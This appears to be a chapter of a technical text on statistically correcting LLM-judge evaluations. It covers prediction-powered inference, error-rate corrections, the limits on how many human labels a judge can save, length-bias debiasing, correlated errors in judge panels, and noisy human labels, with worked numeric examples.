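A language model can cheaply grade 10,000 answers, while people may have time to grade only a few hundred. Developers can combine both sets of grades to measure how often a system is right, as long as they aren't using the grades as training rewards. The model's grades reduce noise in the estimate, and the human grades show how far off the model is.

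On its own, the judge's average can be badly wrong. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers the same and changed only the balance of accepted and rejected examples in the judge's prompt. When most of the examples were acceptances, measured accuracy on one benchmark rose by 26.8 percentage points. An equal skew toward rejection left the judge close to human consensus.

A judge can reverse a ranking if it is weaker than the models it grades. Suppose a judge answers yes/no questions itself, gets 84% right, and uses its own answers as the key. Two models get all of those questions right and have true scores of 88% and 92%. They disagree with the judge only where it is wrong, on 4% and 8% of questions, so it gives them 96% and 92%. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that such a judge always reverses the ranking of models that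 get right everything it gets right.

### Prediction-powered inference

Let m be the judge's grade for an answer and Y the human label, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The judge grades N answers, and people label n of them. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimates the system's true success rate, μ, as

average of m over all N answers + average of (Y − m) over the n labelled answers.

This is the correction formula that Meta used for its stand-in measures. The judge's bias enters the two terms with opposite signs and cancels, however bad the judge is, provided the labelled answers are a random sample. The variance is approximately

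Var(m)/N + Var(Y − m)/n.

Suppose a system gets 60% of 10,000 answers right, and the judge passes 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The judge's average is then about 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. People label a random sample of 300 answers and find 62% right, while the judge passes 67% of the same 300. The corrected estimate is 0.66 + (0.62 − 0.67) = 0.61.

The judge disagrees with people on 18% of answers, so Var(Y − m) is 0.18 − 0.06² = 0.176. The variance of the estimate is 0.224/10,000 + 0.176/300 = 0.00061, which gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The 300 labels alone would give 2.8 points. Having the judge grade a million answers would barely help, because the first term accounts for only 4% of the variance.

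A tuned version gives the judge less weight when its grades are less informative:

average of Y over the labelled answers + λ × (average of m over all answers − average of m over the labelled answers).

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 uses only the trusted labels. The best λ is Cov(Y, m)/Var(m) divided by 1 + n/N. Without the division, this is the formula for the best control-variate coefficient in poker. Here the best λ is 0.62, which lowers the standard error to 2.2 points.

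Either version can give a biased estimate if the answers to label are chosen in a biased way. If people labelled only answers the judge had rejected, they would find about 18% of them right, and the ordinary PPI estimate would be 0.66 + 0.18 = 0.84. Using earlier labels to choose what to label next also breaks the basic assumption. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on PPI for AI evaluation assumes a fixed sampling plan, and extends the method to rankings where earlier votes influence which models people compare next.

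### Correcting through error rates

An older correction, from disease screening, uses the judge's error rates. If the judge accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share g of right ones, then

μ = (judge's average − f)/(1 − f − g).

In the example, this gives (0.66 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.60. The denominator is J, which we used earlier to measure how much of the training signal remains after a verifier's random errors.

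The precision of this method depends on how well the evaluator knows f and g. The table compares the methods for the same 10,000 graded answers.

| Method | Standard error (percentage points) | Human labels needed for the same precision without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| 300 human labels alone | 2.8 | 300 |
| PPI | 2.5 | 393 |
| Tuned PPI | 2.2 | 479 |
| Error rates estimated from the 300 labels | 3.7 | 179 |
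| Error rates known exactly | 0.8 | 3,850 |

When the error rates are estimated from 300 labels, the corrected estimate is less precise than one that ignores the judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that unless the judge is perfect, PPI is more precise for large random samples than a correction with estimated error rates.

They also tested the methods on people's votes between three pairs of AI models, using 41–49 labels per pair. The 90% confidence intervals for a model's win rate were 0.27–0.30 wide with tuned PPI and 0.76–0.96 wide with estimated error rates, which is most of the range from 0 to 1. By the standard formula, the labels alone would give intervals about 0.25 wide, so these judges, whose J was only 0.14–0.46, seem to have added almost nothing.

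Error-rate correction does have the advantage of working even when the share of right answers differs between the labelled set and the set being graded. Suppose the 300 labelled answers came from an older collection in which only half were right. The judge would pass 60% of them, so PPI would subtract 0.10 and report 0.56 instead of 0.60. Tuned PPI would report about 0.54. The error-rate formula would still average about 0.60, because f and g do not depend on how many answers are right. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for this reason in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

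They also calculate that a judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be correct more than 85% of the time before correcting its results with estimated error rates can beat using human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every new model can give badly wrong estimates. The table gives the estimated accuracy of Gemma 3 12B minus that of Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, with Mistral Large as the judge.

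| Subject | True gap (points) | Raw judge grades | Shared error rates | Tuned PPI, separate labels for each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |

When the judge has the same error rates on both models, the correction divides the raw gap by J. In biology, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers, which turns the raw gap of −12.7 into about −33. But J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, so the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Applying Qwen's J to both models more than doubled a gap that was already in the wrong direction.

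Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model, which requires much of the labelling that sharing was meant to save. The shared correction can still give a bad result when a check finds no detectable difference in J between the models. This happened in math, where it reported a clear lead for Qwen. Tuned PPI correctly put Gemma ahead in biology but overstated its lead, and the 95% interval excluded the true gap.

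### Why a judge rarely saves more than half the labels

Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, an unbiased correction can at most halve the number of human labels needed. An evaluator who would need 1,000 labels without a judge still needs at least 500 with one, however many answers the judge grades.

The first step of the proof shows that, with pass/fail grades and a random sample of labels, no unbiased method has a lower variance than optimally tuned PPI. Even with unlimited judge grades, tuned PPI multiplies the effective number of labels by

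1/(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the human labels. The second step shows that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right.

For example, suppose a model gets 90% of answers right and the judge grades 90% of them correctly. The most useful judge with this accuracy errs only by rejecting right answers. It rejects all the wrong answers, which are 10% of the total, and an equal number of right ones. Every accepted answer is right, so the only remaining variance comes from the rejected answers, half of which are right. That variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, compared with 0.09 without the judge, so each trusted label is worth 0.09/0.05 = 1.8 labels used without the judge. As the model's and the judge's accuracies both approach 100%, this factor approaches two.

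A high agreement rate does not guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of trusted labels needed. A judge that passed 90% of this model's answers at random would agree with people 82% of the time and have the right average, but its grades would not help distinguish good answers from bad ones.

Dorner and colleagues then calculated, on real benchmarks, the largest factor by which a judge could reduce the number of trusted labels needed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the factor stayed below two except when leading models of 2024 graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, it sometimes came close to two but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its pass/fail verdicts raised the factor. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, it slightly exceeded two for the weaker Llama 3 70B but remained below two for the stronger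 Claude 3.5.

The limit is higher when grading is easier than answering, as it may well be for a judge with a reference answer. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum factor is four. In the example with 10,000 answers, the judge was right 82% of the time and the system only 60%, so the limit of two did not apply. Even so, tuned PPI made 300 labels worth only 479.

The proof also doesn't rule out methods that accept some bias. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the system's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, while restricting the error rates to a range that is plausible given the human labels. This reduced squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped answers by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest with few labels.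 They are useful, but most of the human labelling is still needed.

### Removing a length bias can remove quality

PPI corrects a system's average grade but doesn't explain the judge's errors or correct individual grades. Evaluators who want to rank individual answers often try to remove a specific bias instead, such as a preference for long answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng et al., 2026) shows that a judge's comparisons alone are not enough to determine how large that bias is.

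With a length bias, the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula is

q_A − q_B + c(x_A − x_B),

where q is an answer's quality, x is its length and c is the judge's taste for length. Adding δx to every answer's quality and subtracting δ from c leaves every gap unchanged. If a long answer beats a short one 60% of the time, it may be better, or the judge may like length, and both explanations predict exactly the same votes. In tests with real judges, collecting 26 times as many comparisons provided no information about c.

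A program that estimates c therefore has to add an assumption, usually that length and quality are unrelated, and its results depend on whether that assumption is true. LLMBar is a benchmark with wrong answers designed to look attractive. On one part of it, a correction for length and formatting, fitted with the help of human labels, raised agreement with the human verdicts from 58% to 86%.

On SummEval, where people also tended to rate longer summaries higher, the ranking found 52% of the best summaries before the supposed bias was removed and 43% after. On Nectar, where GPT-4's rankings served as the truth and also tended to put longer answers higher, it found 58% of the best answers before and 52% after.

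A few trusted comparisons can help evaluators decide whether to use the correction. Xu and colleagues turned it on only if it improved agreement with those comparisons. Where length reflected quality, this rule never turned the correction on when there were at least ten trusted comparisons, in 6,000 trials for each number of comparisons. But the rule was cautious, turning on a helpful correction only 59% of the time even with 40 trusted comparisons.

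Another solution is to show the judge a short and a long version of the same content. The quality terms then cancel, so the judge's preference reveals c, which measures how much the judge rewards elaboration. Finding out whether readers also value elaboration still requires human labels.

### Panels with shared errors

Evaluators often hope that several judges will cancel out one another's errors. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, their votes contain about as much information as

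n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent votes. However many judges are added, this number cannot exceed 1/r.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on questions with 100 human labels each. On the first dataset, the average correlation between judges' errors was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of questions, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On the other two datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all give the same wrong answer. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors.

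Panels can still be worth using, partly because evaluators need human labels to find out which judge is best. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 judge configurations that was worth only about 2.6 independent votes but still beat each of its members. Configurations from the same model family had more strongly correlated errors (0.53) than configurations from different families (0.34), so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), a small model's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

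Better judges may share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, all from different companies. On one benchmark, the three were 91–93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent votes. Adding three Gemini models and five weaker open models raised this to 3.8, but the extra independent information did not always make up for the less accurate judges. The larger panel's majority was less accurate than the smaller panel's on this benchmark (91.5% compared with 93.3%) and more accurate on a second (71.3% compared with 68.0%).

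Shared errors also make differences between systems look more certain than they are. In repeated samples of 100 comparisons graded by ten judges, Hossain and colleagues found a significant difference 79% of the time when they counted all 1,000 votes as independent, but only 52% of the time when they counted each comparison once. An evaluator can avoid this by first averaging the panel's votes on each answer. That average can also serve as m in PPI, where the human labels correct the judges' shared error.

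### When the human labels are wrong

All of these corrections use the human labels as ground truth. Lee and colleagues, for example, assume that people agree or have a fixed way of settling disagreements.

If the aim is to measure how many people would approve of an answer, disagreement among people makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, because one randomly chosen person's vote has the right average. The noise in that vote adds to Var(Y − m). More human labels will reduce the effect of that noise on the estimate, but more judge grades will not.

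Random labeling mistakes can bias the average when each answer is either right or wrong. If people mislabel 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, a system that is right 90% of the time appears to be right 82% of the time. As with an imperfect judge, the ranking of systems stays the same but the gaps between them shrink, here by a fifth. The mistakes cancel in the average, and only make it less precise, if right answers marked wrong are as common overall as wrong answers marked right.

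PPI does not remove a bias that the labellers share. If they approve five percentage points more answers than they should, PPI still cancels the judge's own error, but the corrected estimate is five points too high. In the worked example, tuned PPI has a standard error of 2.2 points, so this bias would be more than twice the standard error. If the labellers prefer confident or flattering answers, the system that writes more of them will also get an unfair advantage in a comparison. A judge trained on similar people's votes may share that preference, and its agreement with the labels would then hide the problem.

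Dorner and colleagues point out that crowdworkers with poor instructions are biased graders too, so evaluators should correct their labels in the same way. Experts can regrade a random sample of the crowd's labels, and the evaluator can add the average difference to the estimate. If experts regrade 60 of the 300 labels and disagree with 10% of those 60, the average difference has a standard error of about four points. By the rule that Darmon and colleagues derived at Meta, this second correction reduces error if the crowd's bias is five points but increases it if the bias is three.
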